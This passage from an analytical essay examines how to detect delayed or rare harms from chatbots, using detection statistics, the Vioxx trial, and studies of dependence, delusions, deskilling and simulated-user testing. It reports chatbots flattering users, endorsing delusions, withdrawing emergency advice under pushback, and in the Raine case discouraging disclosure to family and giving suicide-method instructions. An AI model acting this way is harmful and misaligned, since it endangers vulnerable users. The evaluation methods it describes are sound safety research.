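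Each person has a chance of p × F(t) of becoming a visible case by day t. If one person's outcome doesn't affect another's, the chance that there are no cases at all is (1 − pF(t))^N, which is almost exactly exp(−NpF(t)) when the harm is rare. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

1 − exp(−N p F(t)).

Suppose 2,000 people try a model that would eventually harm 0.1% of them, or two people on average. The harm takes 60 days to appear on average, and the delay follows an exponential distribution, so the probability that a case has appeared by day t is F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/60). Under this distribution, a case that has not yet appeared has the same chance of appearing the next day, however many days have passed. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a real chatbot.

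| Length of test | Share of cases visible | Expected cases among 2,000 people | Chance of at least one case | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 0.22 | 20% | 27,200 |
| 28 days | 37% | 0.75 | 53% | 8,000 |
| 90 days | 78% | 1.55 | 79% | 3,900 |

Even a test that never ended would reach only 86%, because a group of 2,000 will sometimes contain nobody whom the model would harm.

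A company can make up for a short test by recruiting more people, as in the last column, only if some cases appear early. Suppose instead that each case passes through four stages, such as heavier use and then lost sleep, and each stage lasts 15 days on average. The average delay is still 60 days, but hardly anyone gets through all four stages in a week. The chance of seeing a case among 2,000 people is now 0.3% after 7 days, 21% after 28 and 82% after 90. A 7-day test would need about 2.2 million people for a 95% chance of seeing a case, instead of 27,200.

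The risk of harm can also fall over time. Hospital Pharmacy Europe describes drug reactions that follow the first dose and others that appear early and fade as treatment continues. Running a trial for longer does little to help detect these harms, and a trial that enrols only established users could miss them.

The formula also assumes that testers recognise every visible case. If they recognise only one in ten, the 28-day chance in the table falls from 53% to 7%. If nobody is looking for the harm, the chance is close to zero however many people use the model.

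### What it means to find nothing

When a test of n people finds no cases of a harm, the rule of three puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the harm's true rate at about 3/n. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − r)^n, which equals 5% when r is about 3/n. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, trace the rule's first discussion in medical journals to 1975.

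If a test finds no cases among 2,000 people, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.15%, or 150,000 people in a service with 100 million users. This limit applies only to harm visible during the test. To get a limit on eventual harm, the planner has to divide it by F(t). After a week, the result is 1.4% with the exponential curve and 110% with the four-stage curve. Because the second limit is above 100%, the test can't rule out any rate of eventual harm under that curve.

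People read zero cases as zero risk. *Comment on Värendh et al*, published in 2026, criticises an economic model of a hearing implant that assumed no patient would need it removed in 15 years, because none of 51 patients had needed it removed in six months. By the rule of three, the true removal rate could have been as high as almost 6% in those six months alone. When the original analysts used the removal rate of a similar device instead, the estimated health gain fell by 92%.

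Drug regulators have turned this arithmetic into a standard. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995) is an international guideline for drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 taking the drug for six months and 100 for at least a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the one-year rate of such reactions is probably no higher than 3%. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Larger or longer trials are required when there is reason to suspect late harm, such as a problem with a related drug.

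About 80% of new drugs for chronic use in the European Union met the minimum patient numbers, according to *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*. An AI company that copied the one-year requirement would delay each model by about as long as OpenAI took to make five major updates to GPT-4o.

The same calculation works for a model's replies, with repeated runs of a prompt in place of people. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it generated 10,000 varied replies to each request, 74% got at least one harmful reply.

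Many tests run each prompt only a few times. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three tries. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few tries, but by the exact calculation, three tries without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

Testers can fix this with computing power rather than extra weeks of testing. Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed by steering a copy of the model towards unsafe answers, then weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators may not have. Small changes of wording could also shift the probability of harm by several orders of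 magnitude, so testers may learn little about a paraphrase from 10,000 runs of the original prompt.

### When the condition already exists

Seeing a case proves little if the condition also occurs without the chatbot. Some people who have never used one develop psychosis, so testers have to show that the new model makes psychosis more common, which takes far more participants than finding a single case.

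Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a figure that comes from OpenAI's own estimate for ChatGPT, and a new model doubles that to 0.14%. The company gives the new model to one group and keeps another on the old one. *Statistical primer* gives the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = [1.960 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

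Here a and b are the two rates and m is their average. The 1.960 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally safe. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.07% and 0.14%, n is roughly 33,600, and the company would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at the lower rate, it would need about 4,300 people.

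Studies of common conditions need far fewer patients. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* puts the total at 870 patients, followed for a month, to tell a monthly rate of 1 in 10 from 1 in 20. Detecting a smaller increase in a rare condition, such as a rise of a tenth from 0.07% to 0.077%, takes about 2.35 million people in each group.

A large increase in a harm can look small in a short test if the harm takes time to appear. Suppose the new model eventually doubles the rate, but only 11% of the extra cases are visible after a week, as in the first example. A one-week comparison would then need almost 2 million people in each group to detect the increase. Very few tests before release could be that large, though a popular chatbot has enough users for one after release.

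Imprecise measurement further increases the number of people the company needs. If reviewers miss half the cases in both groups, that number doubles. Hammad and colleagues also warn about checking many outcomes at once. A team that compares 20 unrelated harms at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the new model is no worse than the old.

The rule of three gives a weak bound here too. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, with no cases of liver failure. The rule caps the rate at 1 per 1,000 person-years, but the normal rate is 1 per 100,000. The drug could multiply the risk of liver failure by almost a hundred and still produce no cases in this group.

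### What the formula hides

Because p is an average, it can hide a small group at high risk. Suppose the model would harm 10% of a group that makes up 1% of users, and nobody else. The average is still 0.1%. If testers recruit 200 people from that group, they have an 89% chance of seeing a case within a week, compared with 20% for 2,000 randomly chosen users. But this trial would expose people to a harm the testers already suspect, so it would need informed consent and clinical supervision. A trial of enthusiastic volunteers may include nobody from the group.

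Days are also a crude measure of exposure, since someone who chats for three hours a day accumulates as much use in one week as someone who chats for 15 minutes a day does in 12 weeks. Given the results of OpenAI's study with MIT, heavy users are a sensible group to watch first. Recruiting them speeds up the test if the harm depends on hours of use, but they may take nearly as long as anyone else to show a harm that depends on months of seeing less of their friends.

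A longer conversation is more likely to contain a harmful reply, even if each reply is no more dangerous than the last. With a 0.1% chance of harm per reply, a conversation with 40 replies has a 3.9% chance of containing at least one harmful one. The chance per reply may also rise as the conversation goes on, as the *FIGS* results suggest for sycophancy. Testers who sample only opening replies, even a million of them, do not measure how often long conversations contain a harmful reply.

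Memory creates a similar gap. A test account usually starts empty, while a real user may have months of stored conversations that influence each new answer. Because memory can worsen faults such as sycophancy, a test without it may underestimate p.

Some harms do not show up in any single reply. A chatbot could answer a lonely user kindly every evening for three months, and a grader might reasonably pass every answer, while the user gradually stops calling friends. For that grader, F(t) is zero on every day of the test. To detect this harm, testers would have to track the user over time or use a proxy measure.

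### Vioxx and the 18-month dispute

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) shows how hard it can be to tell a delayed harm from one that a trial was too small to detect. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial of whether it prevented bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports the trial's results for heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. The investigators randomly assigned 1,287 people to take rofecoxib daily for three years and 1,299 to take a placebo. Outside experts confirmed each event without knowing which treatment the person had taken.

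| Period | Vioxx: events | Placebo: events | Vioxx: rate per 100 patient-years | Placebo: rate per 100 patient-years | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 18 | 22 | 20 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19 to 36 | 24 | 6 | 1.71 | 0.38 | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 | 26 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the extra risk became apparent after 18 months and that event rates had been similar until then. Merck used this finding in court to argue that short-term use was safe, according to Prakash's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006).

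The table only weakly supports that claim. The confidence interval for the first 18 months runs up to 2.15, so it includes the near-doubling of risk found over the whole trial. The difference between the groups in the second half also comes more from the placebo group, whose rate fell by two thirds, than from the Vioxx group, whose rate rose by less than a third. There is no obvious reason a placebo would start protecting people after 18 months, and with only six events, chance could explain much of the fall. The investigators also chose the 18-month split after seeing the data.

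The trial was too small to reliably detect a 50% increase over the early placebo rate. By the sample-size formula, detecting an increase of that size, roughly from 1.5% to 2.25%, takes about 5,100 people in each group, and this trial had a quarter of that.

In June 2006, the *New England Journal of Medicine* issued a correction to its report of a Vioxx trial. The investigators had tested whether the relative risk changed over time, but had used time where their plan specified its logarithm. HealthDay reported that the correction removed the sentence about similar rates in the first 18 months. The cardiologist Steven Nissen wrote that the curves generally began to separate within four to six months. The journal's statistical consultant, Stephen Lagakos, noted that 32% of the Vioxx group had stopped treatment early, compared with 25% of the placebo group, which may have biased the estimates.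 He concluded that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe, according to Physician's First Watch (2006). Merck stood by the 18-month figure.

The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included events after people had stopped treatment. It counted a narrower set of outcomes and found 59 events in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk did not change substantially over time. The investigators considered this compatible with an early increase in risk, but John Baron, who led the analysis, said the numbers were too small to establish when the risk began or ended, according to MDedge.

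Other trials also point to an early risk. According to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, a 2004 combined analysis of trials found extra heart attacks in both short and long trials and disputed the 18-month delay. Mukherjee (2001) reported that in an earlier trial of 8,076 patients, those taking Vioxx had 2.38 times the risk of clotting events of those taking naproxen, another painkiller. But that trial had no placebo group, and one explanation at the time was that naproxen protected the heart.

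The drug was therefore more likely to have carried an early risk that the trial was too small to reveal than to have been harmless for the first 18 months, although nobody has established when the risk began. The number of cases depends on p multiplied by F(t), so a low early count doesn't show planners whether a harm is slow, and needs a longer test, or rare, and needs more people. In Merck's trial, blood pressure had risen by the fourth week, which was an earlier warning sign, but the rise did not explain the clotting events.

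### Sorting harms before choosing a test

A planner can sort harms by how soon they appear, how often they occur, and whether a grader could recognise them in a single output. The delays and frequencies below are rough judgements, and measurements are preferable where they exist.

| Harm | Onset delay | Frequency | Visible in a single output? | What a few days of testing can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
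| Help with cyberattacks | None | Few users try, but testers can try at will | Yes: the attack works or fails | Most of it, with skilled testers |
| Dangerous instructions on rare tries | None | Perhaps 1 reply in 10,000 | Yes | Most of it, with thousands of runs per prompt |
| Flattery of the kind in the withdrawn GPT-4o update | None | Common | Yes | Most of it, if a test exists |
| Sycophancy that builds up in a conversation | Minutes to hours | Common in long conversations | Only in later replies | Much of it, with simulated conversations |
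| Worsening delusions | Days to months | Rare, and present without chatbots | The reply may be; the person's decline is not | Replies that endorse delusions |
| Emotional dependence | Weeks to months | Uncertain, probably higher in heavy users | Partly | Proxy measures only |
| Withdrawal from friends | Months | Uncertain, and present without chatbots | No | Almost nothing directly |

Help with cyberattacks may be the most severe harm in the table, but it is also one of the quickest to test for. The detection formula does not include severity. Testers can ask for the attack themselves instead of waiting for a malicious user, and they see the result as soon as the attempt ends. They don't need a comparison group to know whether the model broke into a simulated network. If the model succeeds in 5% of attempts, 60 attempts give testers a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and they can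 run many attempts at the same time. If all 60 fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 5%, but only for that task and set-up. METR ran into this limit with o1-preview.

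## Harms that build up over weeks and months

The delays given above for the onset of emotional dependence, worsening delusions and withdrawal from friends were rough judgements. Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure some of these delays by following the same people over time. So far, the longest studies have had the weakest comparison groups, which makes it hard to separate the effects of chatbots from problems people already had, such as loneliness or mental illness.

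### Emotional dependence and loneliness

In late 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab carried out research that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial that 981 people completed. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the trial and adds a survey and an analysis of real conversations.

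Participants agreed to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions and one of three tasks. The versions were text only, a voice with an engaging personality, and a voice with a more distant, professional one. For the task, some people got a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

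Questionnaires covered loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. The researchers measured loneliness and socialising at the start, but didn't measure dependence and problematic use until the end of week one. Any dependence that formed in the first few days was therefore counted as part of the starting level.

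After four weeks of using ChatGPT, participants in the trial were on average less lonely but also socialised less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether the same changes would have happened without it. The trial is better suited to comparing versions of ChatGPT. About 327 people used each one, which by the usual formula gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations.

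For the same amount of use, people who used either the neutral or the engaging voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people who used text. But long use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than long use of text. People given personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who talked freely, and these differences faded with longer use. Participants who began with high dependence or problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text.

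Adjusting for time spent makes these comparisons less reliable, because the version people used may have affected how long they talked. Among the 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set task. If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, comparing people who talked for the same amount of time hides some of that harm.

The heaviest users had statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence and problematic use. But the researchers randomised the version and the task, not the amount of use. Someone going through a divorce might talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer friends, and someone who is already becoming dependent will use it more. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary of the research, describes the link as a correlation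 and adds that meaningful changes may take longer than four weeks to observe. A trial that limited the time a random subset of heavy users spent on ChatGPT would provide much better evidence.

Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, and those who found the chatbot upsetting or boring may have been more likely to drop out.

For the survey, OpenAI collected 4,076 responses in November 2024. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. The other 2,333 came from randomly selected users of that mode. The power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although the voice mode had launched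 first on phones.

OpenAI used automated classifiers to search the logs of more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or affection. It followed about 6,000 heavy users over three months. Most showed these signs rarely or never, while a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Among people active on at least 14 days, the signs mostly held steady or declined, but became more frequent in a small group. OpenAI could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives had caused the increase, and the logs did not show whether anyone's health had got worse.

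### Trials of warmer chatbots and studies lasting a year

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that tests the effects of repeated use more directly. The researchers altered an open model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to actively seeking a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

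At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points, but attachment had grown. Over the month, sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose over time, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. A month with a warm version also raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points, while a single conversation had no clear effect. A one-session test would have shown that people found the warm versions more engaging, but it would have missed most of the attachment.

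Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so earlier loneliness is unlikely to explain these differences. Despite the greater attachment, the warm versions had almost no effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

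People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. They did about as well as people who had talked to the model only once, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm, but this second comparison was not randomised. Emotional topics increased reliance in this trial, whereas personal topics were associated with less dependence in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The two trials used different questionnaires and compared these conversations with different alternatives.

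Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version of an AI instead of a cold one, one additional person would come to want the AI more while liking it less. If the conversations were also emotional, there would be one additional person for every 11. These estimates are based on people's ratings and are not diagnoses of addiction.

Users' attachment to a chatbot may be easiest to see when their access ends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers of ChatGPT's voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when their work finished. Years earlier, users of the companion app Replika became distraught when it began charging for erotic messages, and some said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal tendencies. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some people felt they had lost a friend. A trial in which all participants keep their chatbot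 could miss this distress.

Not every trial found an effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for 21 days and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and the word games proved more habit-forming in a follow-up four weeks later. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it is decent evidence against a large effect within three weeks but could easily have missed a small one.

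An earlier five-week experiment, in 2024, also found no increase in dependence, although participants asked to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes became more attached to it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of its 149 participants a year later. Problematic use averaged 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Participants assigned to use a chatbot every day during the experiment did not differ significantly from the others. The experiment had not measured problematic use, so the follow-up can't show whether it had grown.

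People's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use better than most of their personal characteristics did. Participants who had turned to AI for company or escape in 2024 scored about half a point higher on problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this link than frequency of use did. Emotional use is therefore a plausible early warning sign, but someone already in difficulty may both seek comfort from AI and struggle to stop using it.

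Neither an existing mental health condition nor loneliness significantly predicted problematic use, although the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. Some of the people who would have been most informative also dropped out. Among those who did not return, 74% had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters and AI companions, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavy use at the start tended to continue, and continued heavy use went with lower wellbeing, mostly among people who spent less time with others in person. The links were small. A rise of one standard deviation in initial use went with a fall of about 0.02 to 0.03 in later wellbeing by this route. The second survey measured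 chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't establish which changed first, and losing friends could have led people to use the chatbot.

The best evidence on how soon these harms appear is that warm chatbots can cause attachment within four weeks. None of these studies establishes whether attachment becomes a dependence that disrupts someone's life, or how long that would take. The trials lasting about a month found no clear evidence that the chatbot itself made people lonelier. The association found over a year could mean that chatbot use increases loneliness or that loneliness increases chatbot use.

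### Delusions and suicidal thinking

Researchers can't ethically give people a chatbot to see whether it makes them delusional or suicidal, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. Some people were affected for only a few hours, others for weeks or months.

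This count shows that such crises occur, but not how often. Reporters went looking for cases and may have missed many others. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so some would have had a crisis while using it by coincidence. A person in early psychosis may spend nights talking to a chatbot because they are already ill. Even then, a chatbot that endorses their beliefs could make the illness worse.

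The case of Adam Raine, a California teenager, shows how hard it is to measure the delay before a harm. He signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and died that April. The delay is about a month if counted from the first reported conversation about suicide and longer if counted from his first use, but neither count shows when his suicidal thinking began. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family and, in its final messages, gave instructions about a method.

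His parents sued in August 2025. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) replied that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context, and that the company's response to the court included facts about his mental health and circumstances. Those facts matter, but they would not settle the question of cause, because a person already at high risk can still be harmed by what a chatbot writes. Settling it would require judging what would probably have happened if the chatbot's replies had been different.

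Three suits that Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026 allege harm that developed over months. One concerns 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who, according to the complaint, had no history of mental health problems and died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT over three months. His father describes "a few conversations" in that time, while a lawyer for the family refers to months of them, so it is unclear how much Mathias used ChatGPT. Two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT caused psychosis over several months. These are the plaintiffs' claims, and lawyers choose cases that illustrate their argument, so the suits can't establish how long such harm typically takes to develop.

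Altman has said that serious problems affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the New York Times that this may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. If that range is right, testing for effects on vulnerable people is relevant to a substantial share of the public, although most people prone to delusions will never have a crisis.

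### Why safeguards weakened in long conversations

After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Any long conversation has more chances for a bad reply, and this degradation may also make later replies riskier than earlier ones.

This may happen because the model computes each reply from the conversation so far. A message about suicide in the first exchange closely resembles the examples from its safety training. After 200 messages, the input also contains the user's theories and the model's earlier agreement with them, so agreeing again fits that history best. As Kirk and colleagues point out, companies also usually train models on people's ratings of brief, isolated exchanges, although people use them for months. These causes are plausible, but OpenAI's acknowledgement does not show how much each contributed.

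GPT-5 improved on some of these problems. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition instead of just recommending a crisis line. But it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

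Someone can exchange 200 messages with a chatbot in an afternoon, so even a one-week evaluation window leaves room to test for this fault.

### Loss of skill

Colonoscopy provides unusually good data on whether people lose skills by relying on AI, because clinics already record what doctors find. Some clinics use AI software that highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of Polish doctors who performed some colonoscopies without this software after their clinics had introduced it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of similar software.

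| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Detection without AI, before exposure | 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies | 28.3% of 1,075 | 31.9% of 678 |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies | 27.2% of 1,045 | 36.3% of 476 |
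| Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Polish study compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after, so if the doctors did lose skill, they lost it quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections to the study. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, though a loss of skill would be expected to lower both.

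In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval makes a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely. But the software had not improved their detection rate while they were using it, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The study also had few doctors, and more patients can't make up for that, because the doctors' skill is what might change.

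The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether this software erodes doctors' skill within a year. Even if it does, the loss would matter mainly when the software is absent or wrong, since a doctor and a good program together may find more than the doctor ever did alone.

Evidence from other jobs is thinner. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI to plan radiation treatment. "My intuition is rusting," one clinician said. This is a useful warning, but the study was qualitative, and a remark like this can't show how much anyone's unaided work had worsened.

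People may also fail to gain a skill in the first place. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They were also not significantly more efficient. A before-and-after comparison can't measure this harm, because someone who never learns to debug has no skill to lose, so researchers need a comparison group that learned without AI.

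Tests of a model's answers would miss both problems. A more accurate coding assistant scores better on these tests but may also give its users less reason to practise. To detect lost skill, testers have to measure how well people work without the AI.

### Shifts in belief

A chatbot can also change many people's beliefs by an amount too small for any of them to notice. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI is really conscious, feels emotions and experiences pleasure and pain. After a month, those who used warm versions of a chatbot believed this more strongly than those who used cold ones, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, though most people still thought AI was not conscious. After a single conversation, the difference was less than 1 point and not statistically significant.

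This is good evidence that the model's manner caused the shift and that repeated use mattered. It does not show whether the belief lasted after the trial, or how it would have changed in people who used no AI. Participants' views of their own chatbot changed faster. People with warm versions saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool by about 14 points, and this difference was present by the end of the first week.

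With a few dozen people in each group, a 5-point change would usually be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences of opinion. A company could detect one by randomly assigning a few thousand people to different versions for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did, but only if it decided beforehand which beliefs to ask about.

### Children, older people and the typical user

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that testers assume a "cognitively typical adult" and therefore miss harms to everyone else. Williams and Scurrell divide life into six stages and propose five traits that affect how an AI system might hurt someone: how well the person understands what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning the skill they hand over to it, how much they can do on its advice, and how likely it is to replace human company. Four of the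 five are a particular concern after 65, more than at any other stage. They want independent testers to have a test, a baseline and an alarm threshold for each combination of stage and risk.

Most of the research described here concerns adults. OpenAI and MIT excluded anyone who reported being under 18, and the participants in the Kirk and Suh studies were adults. Excluding children from such experiments protects them, but it leaves very little evidence about how months of chatbot use affect them. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. They calculate that about a fifth of those users spent at least as much time with AI companions as with friends. These figures measure exposure and don't show how many teenagers come to harm.

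Two studies offer a little evidence about age among adults. Suh and colleagues found that older participants reported more problematic use, and age was the only personal characteristic that clearly predicted it. But only four of the 114 participants were over 65, so the result mostly compares people in their forties and fifties with younger adults. Zhang and colleagues found that older Character.AI users tended to use it slightly more intensively a year later, and more for companionship. Neither result shows that a chatbot harms a 75-year-old more than a 35-year-old.

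The claim about company testing is partly out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI had separate tests of emotional reliance for under-18s, and Anthropic's standard safety tests covered child safety. Tests designed for older users are harder to find in the companies' system cards, so the criticism is stronger for that group.

It also explains less than it seems to. Many of the people in the New York Times investigation were working-age adults, including an accountant and a corporate recruiter. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for sycophancy or delusions with an adult user, the test would have revealed the faults that fed their beliefs. Age also doesn't reliably predict who is prone to delusions, so a tester could fill in all six stages and still leave out the people most at risk of them.

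The incidents that Williams and Scurrell collected can't settle the matter. They include a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, an insurer's alleged use of algorithms to deny care to older patients, and a fraud carried out with a deepfake video call. Only some involve chatbots, and several caused harm immediately. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that their record overrepresents severe cases in wealthy Western countries and that nobody has validated the five traits as measures. They also say that nobody has yet documented the erosion of young professionals' judgement.

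Researchers could test this proposal directly by running the same evaluations with users of different ages and counting the faults that appear only with the young or the old. If there are many, tests that assume a typical adult are failing to detect real harms. If most faults also appear with a 40-year-old, companies would gain more from writing the missing tests than from repeating existing ones for every age group.

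## Testing slow harms quickly

Dependence and delusions take weeks or months to develop in a person, but a program playing the user can produce months of conversation with a model in an afternoon. At ten seconds per exchange, 30 daily sessions of 20 exchanges take 100 minutes, and a company can run hundreds of these simulated users at once. Testers can then see whether the model behaves worse as the history builds up, though these measurements are a proxy for harm to real people.

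### How to run a simulated-user test

The testers first write user profiles, preferably from real cases. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm. The researchers, from the MIT lab that had studied ChatGPT with OpenAI, recorded what each chatbot did and what happened to the person. GPT-5 then wrote variations for people of different ages, sexes and incomes, producing 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote the users' messages, following clinical descriptions of how each condition progresses. In one addiction scenario, a young child starts by chatting about a puppy, later calls the chatbot a "secret best friend", and ends up crying and shaking when it doesn't come back.

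Tests that use profiles need comparison cases. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 profiles in 16-turn conversations. It runs the same rising distress with and without a delusion, so that researchers can tell whether the distress or the delusion affects the model. It also makes sense to include a few people who are merely sad or busy, to catch a model that treats everyone as an emergency.

The testers then decide whether the simulated user reacts to the model. The MIT team wrote all its users' messages in advance, so every model received the same words, but the users could not be drawn in by flattery or calmed by good advice. A user who reacts can reveal other faults. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, some chatbots correctly told the user to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the user played the symptom down without adding any medical information. The testers reached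 the chatbots through a WhatsApp number, so they tested the whole product.

A test conversation for a slow harm should continue over several sessions with the product's memory switched on. The program simulating the user has to generate what happened between sessions, including whether the user saw any friends. If the simulated user becomes isolated, that result partly reflects the program's assumptions about how people behave.

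Finally, a grader, usually another AI model, scores every reply. Suppose 0 means that a reply gives a delusion no support and 10 means that it endorses the delusion fully. A model that scores 3 throughout has the same average as one that climbs steadily from 1 to 5, but the second is drifting. The climb could still have an innocent cause, because the user's messages usually become more extreme too. To check, testers can send message number t again in a new chat and calculate

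h(t) = score with the history − score without it.

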